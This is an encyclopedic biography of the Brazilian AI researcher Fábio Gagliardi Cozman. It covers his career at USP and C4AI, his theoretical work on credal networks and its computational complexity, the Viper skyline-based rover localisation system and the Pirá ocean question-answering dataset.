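# Fábio Gagliardi Cozman: career, research and direction of the Center for Artificial Intelligence at the University of São Paulo

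## Education, academic posts and honours

Fábio Gagliardi Cozman is a Brazilian engineer and artificial intelligence researcher, known mainly for work on how machines should represent uncertain knowledge and reason with it. He is a full professor at the Escola Politécnica (Poli), the engineering school of the University of São Paulo (USP), a public state university. He also directs the Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), which is funded jointly by USP, IBM and FAPESP, the state's research funding agency. FAPESP is separate from USP and publishes a record of each project it funds. These records confirm some of Cozman's posts independently of his own accounts.

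In *Fabio Cozman's Home Page*, Cozman lists himself as a professor, director of C4AI and director of USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM). Several of the pages that list his current posts are undated. The home page's footer is dated 2022, but USP created CIAAM only in November 2023, so the text must be later. Calvi (2024), in *Innovations et défis de l'intelligence artificielle au Brésil*, an interview from July 2024, introduces him as professor at Poli and director of C4AI. The latest official date is in the grant record, FAPESP's *Center for Artificial Intelligence*, which names him principal investigator from August 1, 2020 to July 31, 2026. Another FAPESP page, *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)*, lists the term as ending in July 2025, so the agency seems to have extended the grant by a year.

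### From São Paulo to Carnegie Mellon and back

Cozman earned a degree in electrical engineering, specialising in electronics, at USP in 1989 and a master's in mechanical engineering there in 1991. He then took a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, finishing in 1997. The public agency FAPESP gives all three dates in its researcher profile *Fabio Gagliardi Cozman*, which cites his Lattes curriculum as its source. Brazilian researchers enter and update their own CVs in Lattes, a national database, so the information about his two USP degrees is self-reported.

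Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute catalogues Cozman's doctoral thesis, *Decision Making Based on Convex Sets of Probability Distributions* (December 1997), with a technical report number. The thesis covers both reasoning with sets of probabilities when the evidence does not single out one and Viper, a program that estimates a rover's position outdoors from camera images. The catalogue entry does not name a supervisor. On his home page, Cozman says that Eric Krotkov supervised him and that he worked on the Lunar Rover project in the university's Vision and Autonomous Systems Center (VASC) group.

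He was publishing in both fields before he graduated. The bibliography *Fábio Gagliardi Cozman*, from a computer science author index, begins in 1995 with papers at two robotics conferences. By 1996 it includes a planning paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which he later helped to run. It lists at least 183 papers up to 2024.

After the doctorate, Cozman returned to USP and to Poli. He is usually said to have joined the teaching staff there in 1990, received the title of livre-docente in 2003 and become a full professor in 2007. These dates are less certain than those of his degrees, because his home page gives no years for any of his posts at Poli and the FAPESP profile ends with the doctorate. If 1990 is right, he joined the staff a year before his master's and already had a post to return to when he left for Pittsburgh, which would fit his own description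 of the move back as a return.

### What the ranks mean

At USP, a teacher with a doctorate normally starts as *professor doutor*. The next rank, *professor associado*, requires the *livre-docência*, a title above the doctorate that resembles the German Habilitation. To earn it, the candidate submits a thesis or a body of work and takes further tests before a board of examiners. The top rank, *professor titular* (full professor), is a separate post that the university fills by open competition, and an associate professor who does not win one stays an associate professor.

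A USP (2022) notice for six full professorships at its dental faculty in Bauru shows how the competition works for the same rank at a different faculty from Cozman's. Registration was open for 180 days, candidates were selected by credentials and examinations, and the posts required full-time teaching and research. In a speech to seven new full professors, the directorate of the Escola Politécnica da USP (2021) called their rank the highest teaching category and noted that all seven had spent time at prestigious institutions abroad. Cozman's years at Carnegie Mellon fit this pattern. If the dates above hold, he became a full professor ten years after his doctorate.

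Cozman writes that he has also been head of the school's Department of Mechatronics Engineering (mechatronics combines mechanical engineering, electronics and control) and Undergraduate Chair, responsible for the school's degree courses. No independent record gives dates for either post, but Jornal da USP, the university's newspaper, introduced him as a professor in the department in November 2023. He teaches artificial intelligence, machine learning and probability theory.

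On his undated home page, Cozman describes himself as a "level 1C" researcher of CNPq, Brazil's federal research council. CNPq pays productivity fellowships, a monthly stipend on top of a university salary, to researchers selected by committees of their peers in each field. On the scale he uses, the senior category runs from 1A at the top to 1D, with level 2 below it, so 1C is in the lower half of the senior category. His level may have changed since, because CNPq reviews its fellows periodically.

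### Conferences and journals

Cozman's main service to conferences was as programme chair and general chair of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), an annual meeting on how AI systems should represent and manage uncertainty. His home page lists both roles without the years, which are on the conference's own pages. Running conferences accounts for much of a researcher's standing in computer science, because the field publishes a large share of its results there and the organisers decide what gets in.

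In 2011 Cozman was programme co-chair of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) with Avi Pfeffer of the company Charles River Analytics, according to *UAI 2011 Organizing Committee* by AUAI, the association behind the conference. Programme chairs recruit the reviewers, settle disputes between them, make the final choice of papers and edit the proceedings. He and Pfeffer edited the volume for that year's meeting in Barcelona, *UAI 2011, Proceedings of the Twenty-Seventh Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2011). In 2012 Cozman became general chair, responsible for the whole meeting, while Nando de Freitas and Kevin Murphy took over the programme. AUAI announced that edition for August 15 to 17 on Catalina Island, California.

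These meetings were mid-sized and growing. Murphy, in *Google at UAI 2012*, reported 304 submissions, up from 285 the year before, and 216 participants, up from 191. The number of workshops rose from one to four. Murphy took this as a sign of growing interest in machine learning and data analysis generally, which seems a better explanation than the chairs' work. AUAI calls UAI the premier conference on its subject, though it is describing its own event. Cozman's two roles in successive years do show that specialists outside Brazil trusted him with their main meeting.

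Cozman lists himself as a former associate editor of three journals: *Artificial Intelligence*, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*. A speaker profile from the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) shortens the title to "editor", but an associate editor handles individual submissions, finds referees for them and recommends a decision, while the editor-in-chief directs the journal as a whole. The UFMG profile and Underline's *Fabio Cozman*, on a site that hosts conference talks, repeat his own biography almost phrase by phrase and add no independent support or dates. The same is true for his time as an area chair of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where area chairs supervise the reviewing within one part of the programme.

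### The two societies

Cozman's longest documented service is to the Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (SIPTA), whose subject is close to that of his thesis. SIPTA uses "imprecise probabilities" for any mathematical model that measures chance or uncertainty without sharp numerical probabilities. Such a model may give an interval, a set of probabilities or only a ranking of which events are more likely than others. The society's founders first met at a symposium in Ghent in 1999 and, according to SIPTA, created the society in 2002.

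Cozman calls himself a founding member of SIPTA, and the society's list of past committees supports this. It shows him as newsletter editor on the first executive committee, from February 2002 to October 2006, and then as an at-large member until July 2009. He was president from July 21, 2013 to July 13, 2015, between Teddy Seidenfeld and Matthias Troffaes. The president heads the small committee that runs the society, which members elect every two years at their general meeting. A former president who is not re-elected automatically stays on as an advisory member, as Cozman did from 2015 to 2017. Just before his presidency, he helped organise the society's 2013 symposium in Compiègne, France, for which SIPTA thanked him, Thierry Denoeux and Seidenfeld.

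In Brazil, Cozman held the corresponding post as chair of the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Brazilian Computer Society (SBC). The office appears as chair or coordinator in English-language sources and as president in the society's minutes. Those minutes, SBC's *Ata da Plenária Conjunta das Comissões Especiais de Redes Neurais* (2014), record that Heloísa Camargo succeeded him by acclamation at a joint meeting in São Carlos on October 22, 2014. As outgoing president, he kept a seat on the managing committee for 2014 to 2016. The minutes do not give the start of his term, but if it was as long as the next one, he took office in 2012.

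The committee's main business was the national AI conference BRACIS and its companion meeting ENIAC, which in 2014 drew 198 registrations, about R$100,000 in fees and about R$92,000 from three public agencies, including FAPESP. The president presented the committee's bank statement, which showed a balance of R$19,522.44 that July, and reported that the organisers of the 2015 international conference had offered grants for Brazilian students to attend. Those at the meeting voted unanimously to adopt double-blind review for the Brazilian conference, so that authors and referees would not know each other's names, and voted 13 to 3 to bar programme chairs from submitting papers. The chair, or coordinator, of such a committee must follow the society's statute and its regulations for special committees, according to SBC's *Manual para Coordenadores de Comissão Especial* (2024), which was published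 ten years after the minutes.

The same society gave Cozman its prize for scientific merit in artificial intelligence. He does not give the year, but the minutes list the earlier winners as Guilherme Bittencourt (2008), Maria Carolina Monard (2010), and Tarcísio Pequeno and Fernando Gomide (2012), so his award came later. The prize still had no written rules on eligibility or selection in 2014, when that year's meeting appointed four people, not including Cozman, to draft some by March 2015. The prize reflects the judgement of Brazilian colleagues, many of whom he had worked with on the committee, and is best read as a measure of his standing in that community.

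### Colleagues and co-authors

The people who recur in Cozman's career divide roughly between his theoretical work and the centre he directs, C4AI, but Denis Deratani Mauá, of USP's Institute of Mathematics and Statistics, belongs to both groups. He and Cozman wrote a survey of thirty years of research on credal networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with sets of probabilities attached. FAPESP lists Mauá as an associated researcher of C4AI, and the centre's team list, *KEML*, includes him in the knowledge and machine learning group that Cozman leads with Sarajane Marques Peres.

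Cassio de Campos, who co-wrote a 2005 paper with Cozman on how hard such networks are to compute with, was his colleague at USP for a time. A SIPTA biography (2021) lists him as an assistant professor there in 2006, before posts in the United States, Switzerland, Northern Ireland and the Netherlands. He sat on SIPTA's executive committee while Cozman was president, and in 2021 he became programme chair of UAI, ten years after Cozman. José Carlos Ferreira da Rocha wrote with Cozman in 2002 on an exact algorithm for credal networks. Joint papers do not show who supervised whom, so it is safer to call all three men co-authors than former students.

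Anna Helena Reali Costa is a fellow professor at Poli and an associated researcher of C4AI. She and Cozman wrote about the future of AI research in *O futuro da pesquisa em inteligência artificial* (2024), published in the university's magazine *Revista USP*, and worked with other co-authors on a set of test questions about the ocean. She also co-wrote a chapter on the academic history of AI in Brazil for *Inteligência Artificial: Avanços e Tendências*, a Portuguese-language collection that Cozman, Plonski and Neri edited. C4AI names Claudio Pinhanez of IBM, its industrial partner, as deputy director. On applied projects, Cozman has published repeatedly with Eduardo Aoun Tannuri of Poli, including studies on inferring the state of the sea from the motion of a moored vessel.

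## Theoretical work on reasoning with uncertain probabilities

Cozman's doctoral thesis addressed a practical difficulty with Bayesian networks, which researchers had used since the 1980s to let programs reason under uncertainty. A Bayesian network requires an exact number for every probability in it, and often neither experts nor data can supply one. Cozman proposed using a set of probability distributions where there is too little information to justify a single one. In most of his theoretical work since then, he has studied what a network built from such sets means and how much computation it requires.

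Mauá and Cozman (2021), in *30 Years of Credal Networks*, illustrate the difficulty of choosing a single probability with a United States intelligence report on whether the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. The analysts called an attack a serious possibility. When asked for a number, they could only put the probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Entering 0.5 into a program would hide how little they knew. The same problem arises without experts when data are scarce or unreliable.

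### Networks, credal sets and bounds

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows run from each variable (a "parent") to the variables it directly influences (its "children"), and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given each combination of its parents' values. The graph also carries an assumption, the Markov condition: given its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable that is not its descendant. The probability of a complete scenario is then a product of local terms:

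P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The Yugoslav report reduces to eight yes-or-no variables, such as a coup, a decision to invade and a military build-up. A full table of their joint probabilities would need 255 numbers, while the network needs only 18, though each must be specified exactly.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions for the same variable. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For a yes-or-no variable, one interval describes the whole set. For a variable with more values, the set is usually a solid shape with corners, which are called extreme points.

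A credal network keeps the graph of a Bayesian network but replaces each local distribution with a credal set. Choosing one extreme distribution from every local set and multiplying them as in the formula above gives a joint distribution. The strong extension of the network consists of the joint distributions from all such choices, together with all their weighted averages. Mauá and Cozman (2020), in *Thirty years of credal networks*, prove that when the local sets are specified separately and each has finitely many extreme distributions, the lower and upper probabilities always occur at one of these choices. The difficulty in computing each bound is therefore to find the ordinary Bayesian network that produces it.

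In an invented example, A means that a machine has a fault and B means that its alarm sounds. P(A) lies in [0.2, 0.4], P(B|A) in [0.7, 0.9] and P(B|not A) in [0.1, 0.2]. Choosing one endpoint from each interval gives eight possible Bayesian networks. In each network, P(B) is P(A)P(B|A) + P(not A)P(B|not A), and P(A|B) is P(A)P(B|A) / P(B).

| P(A) | P(B\|A) | P(B\|not A) | P(B) | P(A\|B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
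| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | **0.22** (lowest) | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | **0.47** (lowest) |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | **0.86** (highest) |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.48** (highest) | 0.75 |

So the alarm sounds with a probability between 0.22 and 0.48, and if it sounds, the probability of a fault is between about 0.47 and 0.86. The four bounds come from four different rows. For example, the smallest P(B) requires a low rate of false alarms, P(B|not A), while the smallest P(A|B) requires a high one. No single network gives the worst case for every question, so a program has to search again for each question.

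Searching eight rows is easy, but the number of rows grows very quickly. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2002) describes a network of only four variables, three of them parents of the fourth. Each variable has three values, and each local set has three corners. The child needs a separate set for each of the 27 combinations of its parents' values, and each parent needs one set. This makes 30 sets and 3³⁰ combinations of corners, or about 206 trillion.

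### From the thesis to "Credal networks"

In 1997 Cozman wrote a series of technical reports at Carnegie Mellon alongside his thesis. He took the name "quasi-Bayesian" for his approach from the statisticians Giron and Rios, who had set out axioms for it in 1980. In their theory, an agent prefers one plan to another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the agent's set. In *An Informal Introduction to Quasi-Bayesian Theory* (1997), Cozman noted that the original theory did not cover independence or how to update the set on new evidence, and that it had no clear rule for decisions. He tried to fill these gaps with ideas from other authors. *A Derivation of Quasi-Bayesian Theory* (1997) formally derives convex sets of distributions from axioms about preference.

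Two more reports dealt with computation. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Finitely Generated Convex Sets of Distributions* (1997) gives exact and approximate algorithms for networks with a set of distributions at each variable, and analyses when the exact ones become intractable. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Global Neighborhoods* (1997) perturbs the joint distribution as a whole. Both use sets of distributions to test how far a model's answer can move if the builder's probabilities are slightly wrong.

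The thesis came with a program, JavaBayes, that handles single distributions and convex sets in the same way. Da Rocha and Cozman explain that it uses a technique from Cano, Cano and Moral, which adds an extra parent to each variable that has a credal set. The parent works as a switch, with one position for each extreme distribution. In the example above, the switch for P(A) would have the positions 0.2 and 0.4. Any standard algorithm for Bayesian networks can then run on the expanded network, but the program still has to go through the switch settings. Cozman distributed JavaBayes free of charge, and he wrote in the abstract of his thesis that people used it for teaching and research throughout the world, though he gave no figures.

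The main paper of this period is Cozman's *Credal networks*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2000. Mauá and Cozman trace the first Bayesian networks with sets of probabilities to Lamata and Moral in 1990. In *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, Cozman credits the term "credal network" to Marco Zaffalon and prefers it to his own earlier term. Cozman's own contribution was largely to clarify what such a network represents. Earlier authors had mostly taken the strong extension for granted. By the end of the 1990s it was clear that "independent" has several reasonable meanings when probabilities are imprecise, and that the same graph represents a different set of joint distributions under each meaning.

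The choice between strong independence and epistemic irrelevance can change the answer. Strong independence, which the strong extension uses, requires two variables to be independent in the ordinary sense under every extreme distribution. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning the value of one variable leaves the set of beliefs about the other unchanged. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives an example that amounts to two coins, each with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probability that the coins match is 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11 under epistemic irrelevance.

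The choice of independence concept also affects how much computation is needed. In *Computing with Sets of Probability Measures*, Cozman, da Rocha and de Campos report that a chain of four binary variables can have more than 6 million extreme points if each variable is epistemically independent of the earlier ones given its parent. Most later work, including Cozman's own on complexity, uses strong independence.

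### How hard the computation is

Enumeration is infeasible for large networks. From 2002, Cozman and his co-authors worked out when a more efficient method could exist. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case, so they studied whether the upper probability of an event, given some evidence, is above a certain threshold.

A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. It is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes, even if finding that solution may take very long. PP contains counting problems, in which the program must decide whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities have some property. Ordinary inference in Bayesian networks is in PP because computing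 a probability means adding up the probabilities of many scenarios. NP^PP combines NP and PP, covering searches in which checking even one candidate requires solving a counting problem. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

Inference in credal networks under strong independence is NP^PP-complete in general because, as the table above shows, the program searches over rows and has to run a Bayesian network for each one. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* (Cozman, de Campos and colleagues, 2004) sketched a proof. *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks* (de Campos and Cozman, 2005) gave the first thorough analysis. In their 2020 survey, Mauá and Cozman acknowledge that some of the proofs from 2003 and 2004 were sketchy and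 sometimes flawed.

The problem drops to NP-complete on a polytree, a graph with at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Running a single Bayesian network is easy on such a graph, so only the search over rows remains hard. If every variable on the polytree has two values, the problem is in P. This last result comes from Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) rather than Cozman. Their 2U algorithm passes lower and upper bounds from variable to variable without listing the combinations.

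Mauá and colleagues proved in 2013 that inference is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even on trees, where no variable has more than one parent, if the variables have three values. In *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (2014), they showed that this holds even if only one variable has three values and the rest have two.

These are worst cases, and many other cases can be handled. Da Rocha and Cozman showed that when the evidence fixes a variable with no children, the program needs to consider only the largest and smallest probability of the observed value for each combination of its parents' values. In their example of three variables with three values each and five corners per set, this cuts 48,828,125 combinations to 12,800. The 2004 paper recast the whole search as an optimisation problem. Until then, exact methods had handled about 15 variables on polytrees and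 about 8 three-valued variables on denser graphs. On ten networks with 37 three-valued variables, the new method left an average uncertainty of 2.6% around the upper probability, against 22.3% for another approximate method, although it failed on a few networks. Later work by Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon guarantees an approximation to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time if the graph is close to a tree and the number of values per variable is limited.

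### The objection that sets give vague answers

A critic could object that the extra computation produces a worse answer. If the machine's owner wants to stop it when a fault is more likely than not, an interval from 0.47 to 0.86 doesn't settle whether to stop it. Putting the midpoints of the three intervals into one Bayesian network gives about 0.70 with far less computation. In 2004, Cozman and his co-authors acknowledged a version of this problem in probabilistic logic, where a few assessments can easily lead to very wide intervals. They called it "inferential vacuousness".

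The usual answer is that the width of the interval shows how much information is missing. The figure of 0.70 depends on three midpoints that nobody asserted, and the owner would not know that other numbers, just as compatible with the evidence, lead to the opposite conclusion. The best practical support comes from classifiers built on credal networks, which can return several classes when the data do not single out one. Mauá and Cozman describe a system by Soullard and colleagues that recognised the gestures of workers in an aluminium foundry. It returned a single class in more than 90% of cases, and in those cases it was more accurate than the version with exact probabilities. This is a good defence where a person can look at the remaining cases, but it helps less where a machine has to act at once.

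As for cost, the tractable structures offer some relief, but few real problems consist only of two-valued variables on a polytree. A more surprising reply came before the thesis. Cozman and Krotkov (1996), in *Quasi-Bayesian Strategies for Efficient Plan Generation*, described planning problems that are faster to solve with sets than with a single distribution. (Carnegie Mellon's record lists both men, but the paper itself carries only Cozman's name.)

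Cozman introduced the idea with a fable about two archers and a judge who can only tell whether an arrow lands inside a certain circle. One archer buys an expensive bow to hit the exact centre, while the other aims for the circle with a cheap one. The first archer represents a Bayesian, who computes an optimal plan from probabilities that are not precise enough to justify it.

The problem concerned a robot that strikes an object and uses the sound to tell metal from plastic. Each strike carries a penalty, so after each one the robot must choose whether to strike again or answer. The standard method, dynamic programming, approaches the boundary between "continue" and "stop" from both sides, and each round takes more computation than the last. Between the two sides is a region where the best action is still unknown. A robot with a single distribution occupies a point, and must keep computing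 if that point falls in this region. With a set of distributions it occupies a band instead, and as soon as part of the band lies outside the region, it can take an action that is optimal under at least one of its distributions. If the band crosses a boundary, the robot can also detect that its choice is not robust.

In the example, the means of the starting distributions ran from −5 to 5, a range whose width shrinks from 10 to 2 after one strike. Cozman considered ten possible costs per strike, from 0.01 to 0.10. For costs above 0.081, a formula gave the plan without any rounds of computation. A cost of 0.07 required one round, and 0.03 required two. At 0.01 and 0.02 the computation was still heavy, so he had the robot average two strikes at a time.

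The robot needs less computation because it settles for an acceptable action and a warning, whereas a Bayesian would look for the best action. The paper covers one kind of problem, with normally distributed measurements, and gives no running times. Cozman argued that nobody should compute an answer more precisely than the model justifies, and wrote that he was not recommending imprecise models as a way to speed up search. His argument seems right, and the paper shows that using sets of probabilities does not always take more computation, though it usually does for inference in large networks.

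### Logical rules and neural networks

Bayesian and credal networks describe a fixed list of variables, so they cannot directly express a general rule, such as one about all smokers or all pairs of friends. The 2004 paper proposed "relational credal networks" to address this limit. In these, rules about a class of individuals expand into a credal network once the individuals are known. In the 2020s Cozman returned to combining logic and probability, which fits his public view that language models need logical reasoning.

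Some of this work concerns logical credal networks, a language that Qian and colleagues introduced. Users write bounds on the probabilities of logical formulas without having to draw a graph. In one example, the probability of cancer is between 0.03 and 0.04 for a smoker and at most 0.01 for a non-smoker, while other constraints link the smoking habits and friendships of three people. The independence assumptions follow from which propositions appear together in the constraints. Since each friendship in the example depends on the other two, the graph contains cycles, which Bayesian networks forbid.

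In *Markov Conditions and Factorization in Logical Credal Networks*, Cozman (2023) examined what those assumptions imply. He defined a simpler graph, called the "structure" of the network. He proved that if this graph has no directed cycles, the new Markov condition is the same as an established one for chain graphs, which mix arrows with undirected links. If every scenario also has a positive probability, the joint distribution splits into a product of smaller factors, as in a Bayesian network. This guarantee fails when the structure has directed cycles, and Cozman proposed a different reading of the language for that case. The paper is purely theoretical and explains what the language's statements mean. Qian and colleagues had already tested the language on applications.

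The other line starts from answer set programming, in which a user writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions consistent with them. Mauá and Cozman showed how to specify credal sets this way in *Specifying credal sets with probabilistic answer set programming*. Sets of probabilities arise because the rules may allow more than one outcome. Suppose that with probability 0.4 a car has only one free seat, so that either Ann or Bob can come but not both, and that otherwise both come. The rules do not determine who gets the single seat, so the lower probability that Ann comes is 0.6 and the upper probability is 1.

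Mauá, Cozman and their co-authors built this approach into a free program, *dPASP* (2023). It adds "neural facts", whose probabilities come from a neural network such as an image classifier. The network might estimate which digit a picture shows, while the rules specify what must be true of the digits together. Users can choose between several interpretations of the logic and of the probabilities, which the developers present as an advantage over the similar systems NeurASP and DeepProbLog. In preliminary tests, dPASP learned some kinds of model relatively fast. The developers also wrote that it needed more efficient methods for learning and inference before it could handle larger problems. Cozman's work on credal networks had also faced computational difficulties.

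Others are still trying to reduce the computation that credal networks themselves require. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, tested a shortcut on chains of variables. They replaced the probability intervals with belief functions, which assign weight to groups of outcomes as well as to single ones and are quick to combine. In one of their examples the true lower probability is 0.52, but a poorly chosen belief function gives 0.54, which is higher than the evidence supports. They found a translation that always avoids this error for a broad class of intervals. Exact answers are feasible on chains, so they could measure how much precision the shortcut lost. Outside specific settings, the intervals were often too wide to be useful.

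## Tests and data studies, from rover location to questions about the ocean

Cozman's thesis also used sets of probabilities in Viper, its program for locating a rover. His later empirical work includes a collection of test questions about the ocean and a study of how Twitter users came to associate AI with danger.

### Viper: locating a rover by its skyline

People who drive a rover remotely tend to tire and lose their sense of where it is. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page, *Visual Position Estimator*, drivers cannot follow the rover's position and concentrate on the mission at the same time, even with a topographic map. The Moon and Mars have no GPS, and estimates based on wheel turns become less accurate the longer the rover drives. Cozman headed Viper (Visual Position Estimator for Rovers), a project meant to reduce these problems. It is unrelated to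 NASA's later lunar rover of the same name.

Cozman and Krotkov (1996), in *Position Estimation from Outdoor Visual Landmarks for Teleoperation of Lunar Rovers*, described an early version that detected mountains in the images and searched for their peaks on a map. The mature version compares the whole skyline. Carle, Furgale and Barfoot (2010), in *Long-Range Rover Localization by Matching LIDAR Scans to Orbital Elevation Maps*, set out its steps when they rebuilt it for a comparison:

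1. The rover takes pictures in every direction, and software joins them into a panorama.
2. The skyline in the panorama becomes a list of 360 angles, one for each degree of the compass. Each angle gives the height of the skyline above or below the horizontal.
3. A computer has already calculated the skyline that a rover would see from every cell of a terrain map. In each direction, it converts the height of every point on the map to an angle and keeps the largest.
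4. The program compares the measured angles with those predicted for each cell and ranks the cells by probability.

As an invented example of step 3, suppose a mountain on the Moon rises 500 metres above the camera and is 10 kilometres away. The Moon's surface curves away by about 29 metres over that distance, so the mountain appears 2.7 degrees above the horizontal. A hill in front of it, only 100 metres high but 1 kilometre away, appears at 5.7 degrees and hides it. Calculating all the skylines for one map can take days, but the computer does this only once, before the rover needs them.

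The comparison in step 4 assumes that the rover's orientation is already known, for example from the sun's position and a tilt sensor. Small errors in orientation can make a skyline look very different.

The ranking uses Bayes' rule. Let m be the measured skyline and s(p) the predicted skyline at position p. If the errors in the 360 angles are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability density of the measurement is

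P(m | p) = (2πσ²)⁻¹⁸⁰ × exp(−Σ(m − s(p))² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over all 360 directions. When nobody knows in advance where the rover is, every cell starts with the same probability, so the best cell is simply the one with the smallest sum of squared differences.

Viper is linked to Cozman's theory because it uses a range of values for σ instead of a single one, which gives each cell a lower and an upper probability. Viper treats a cell as an equally good answer if its upper probability reaches the best cell's lower probability. If there are many such cells, the driver knows not to rely on the estimate. Carle and colleagues had to correct the formula published in 2000, which was not a valid probability density. The error would cancel out with a single σ, but with a range it can affect which cells count as equally good.

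### How accurate Viper was

Cozman, Krotkov and Guestrin (2000), in *Outdoor Visual Position Estimation for Planetary Rovers*, tested the system on the rounded hills of Pittsburgh, the high desert of Chile, the Apollo 17 landing site and the jagged peaks of the Rockies. According to Carle and colleagues, errors ranged from 84 to 564 metres on more than 14 panoramas from five sites. Each map covered 150 square kilometres at a resolution of 30 metres or finer. With errors of this size, a driver could tell roughly which part of the map the rover was in, but could not use the estimate to steer around a rock.

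The trial closest to real use took place in Chile's Atacama Desert in June and July 1997, where a 725-kilogram robot called Nomad travelled more than 220 kilometres, mostly under the control of drivers in North America. Bapna, Rollins and colleagues (1998) report in *The Atacama Desert Trek* that the skyline method was accurate to between 180 and 360 metres in a search area of 1,600 square kilometres, although their summary table puts the upper figure at 300. Even an accuracy of 360 metres narrows the search to about one four-thousandth of that area. Bapna and colleagues do not say how many panoramas they used. Nomad relied mainly on GPS, with a resolution of about 20 centimetres, so it did not depend on the skyline method.

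Lee, Cheung and Jun (2025) give a better figure in *Hybrid Autonomous Global Localization in the Absence of PNT Infrastructure*, a conference paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They write that Cozman's algorithms achieved accuracies of about 91 metres on images from Earth and Apollo 17, citing papers from 1997 and 2000 without naming the test. The earlier paper, Cozman and Krotkov's *Automatic Mountain Detection and Pose Estimation for Teleoperation of Lunar Rovers* (1997), discusses position results for two areas on Earth, Pittsburgh East and Dromedary Peak, and uses the Apollo 17 pictures to illustrate how the program detects mountains. The 91 metres may therefore come from one of those two areas, but the 2000 tests also included lunar images. Either way, the figure is close to the smallest error reported in 2000 and does not represent Viper's typical accuracy.

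### The comparison on Devon Island

Cozman, Krotkov and Guestrin wrote that Viper greatly surpassed earlier work. Ten years later, Carle and colleagues gave this claim some independent support by calling Viper the state of the art and the most thoroughly tested method for the problem. They then outperformed it with their own program, MOGA. It uses a laser scanner to measure the surrounding terrain in three dimensions and matches the hilltops with those on a satellite map.

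Over two weeks, they collected 37 scans and matching panoramas on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the bare ground resembles the Moon and Mars. When a scan contained enough good features, MOGA's error was no more than 100 metres and usually less than 50. Viper had the same maps and compass headings but generally did worse, and Carle and colleagues describe its failure rate as high. They show its errors only on a logarithmic graph and give no average. For MOGA, the graph uses the worst of 100 trials on each scan, so its better performance does not come from selecting its best results.

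The original Viper might have failed less often. Its code was no longer available, so Carle and colleagues rewrote the program from its published description. They also lacked the theodolite measurements (precise angles taken with a surveying instrument) that the original researchers had used to set the range of σ, so they estimated the range from other panoramas. Devon Island's low hills also gave the program less to match than the Atacama panoramas, which show much greater relief along the horizon.

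Even so, MOGA has an advantage, because a skyline leaves out everything below it and two very different places can have similar skylines. Viper did better in a few cases, notably on a flat site where the laser, with a range of about 1.5 kilometres, detected no usable features but the camera captured a horizon many kilometres away. Both programs did poorly in canyons, where nearby walls blocked the view. Carle and colleagues suggested combining the two methods, which seems sensible given that they fail in different places.

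Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute now lists Viper as inactive, but others have continued with the idea. *Mars rovers localization by matching local horizon to surface digital elevation models* (2017) tests how sensitive the algorithm is to its inputs, using images from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. Lee and colleagues simulated skyline matching near the Moon's south pole, using a map with a resolution of 5 metres. With half the view blocked, they estimated that nearly all errors (three standard deviations) would stay below 5 metres.

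That result is much better than Viper's, but the task was easier. Lee and colleagues made their test skylines by adding errors to skylines calculated from the same map. They also assumed that another method had already narrowed the search to a square 150 metres wide, so no error could exceed about 212 metres. Viper searched whole maps using real photographs.

### Pirá: a test about the ocean

Two decades after Viper, Cozman worked with a group at C4AI on Pirá, a set of questions and answers in Portuguese and English about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change. The centre wanted to build a conversational agent that could answer questions about the "Blue Amazon", Brazil's part of the Atlantic. *The BLue Amazon Brain (BLAB)* (2022) lists Pirá among the agent's main resources. The agent's developers believed Pirá was the first open-ended question-answering dataset with questions in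 Portuguese.

*Benchmarks for Pirá 2.0, a Reading Comprehension Dataset about the Ocean* (Pirozelli, José and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group, which includes Cozman, made the dataset. They collected abstracts of scientific papers about the Brazilian coast and short excerpts from two United Nations reports on the ocean. Students of information systems and computer engineering read these texts and wrote questions and answers in Portuguese and English. They could use automatic translation but had to check the results. The researchers then corrected the language and removed questions that made no sense on their own, such as "What is the aim of the paper?" Finally, annotators answered the questions again, rated them and rephrased them.

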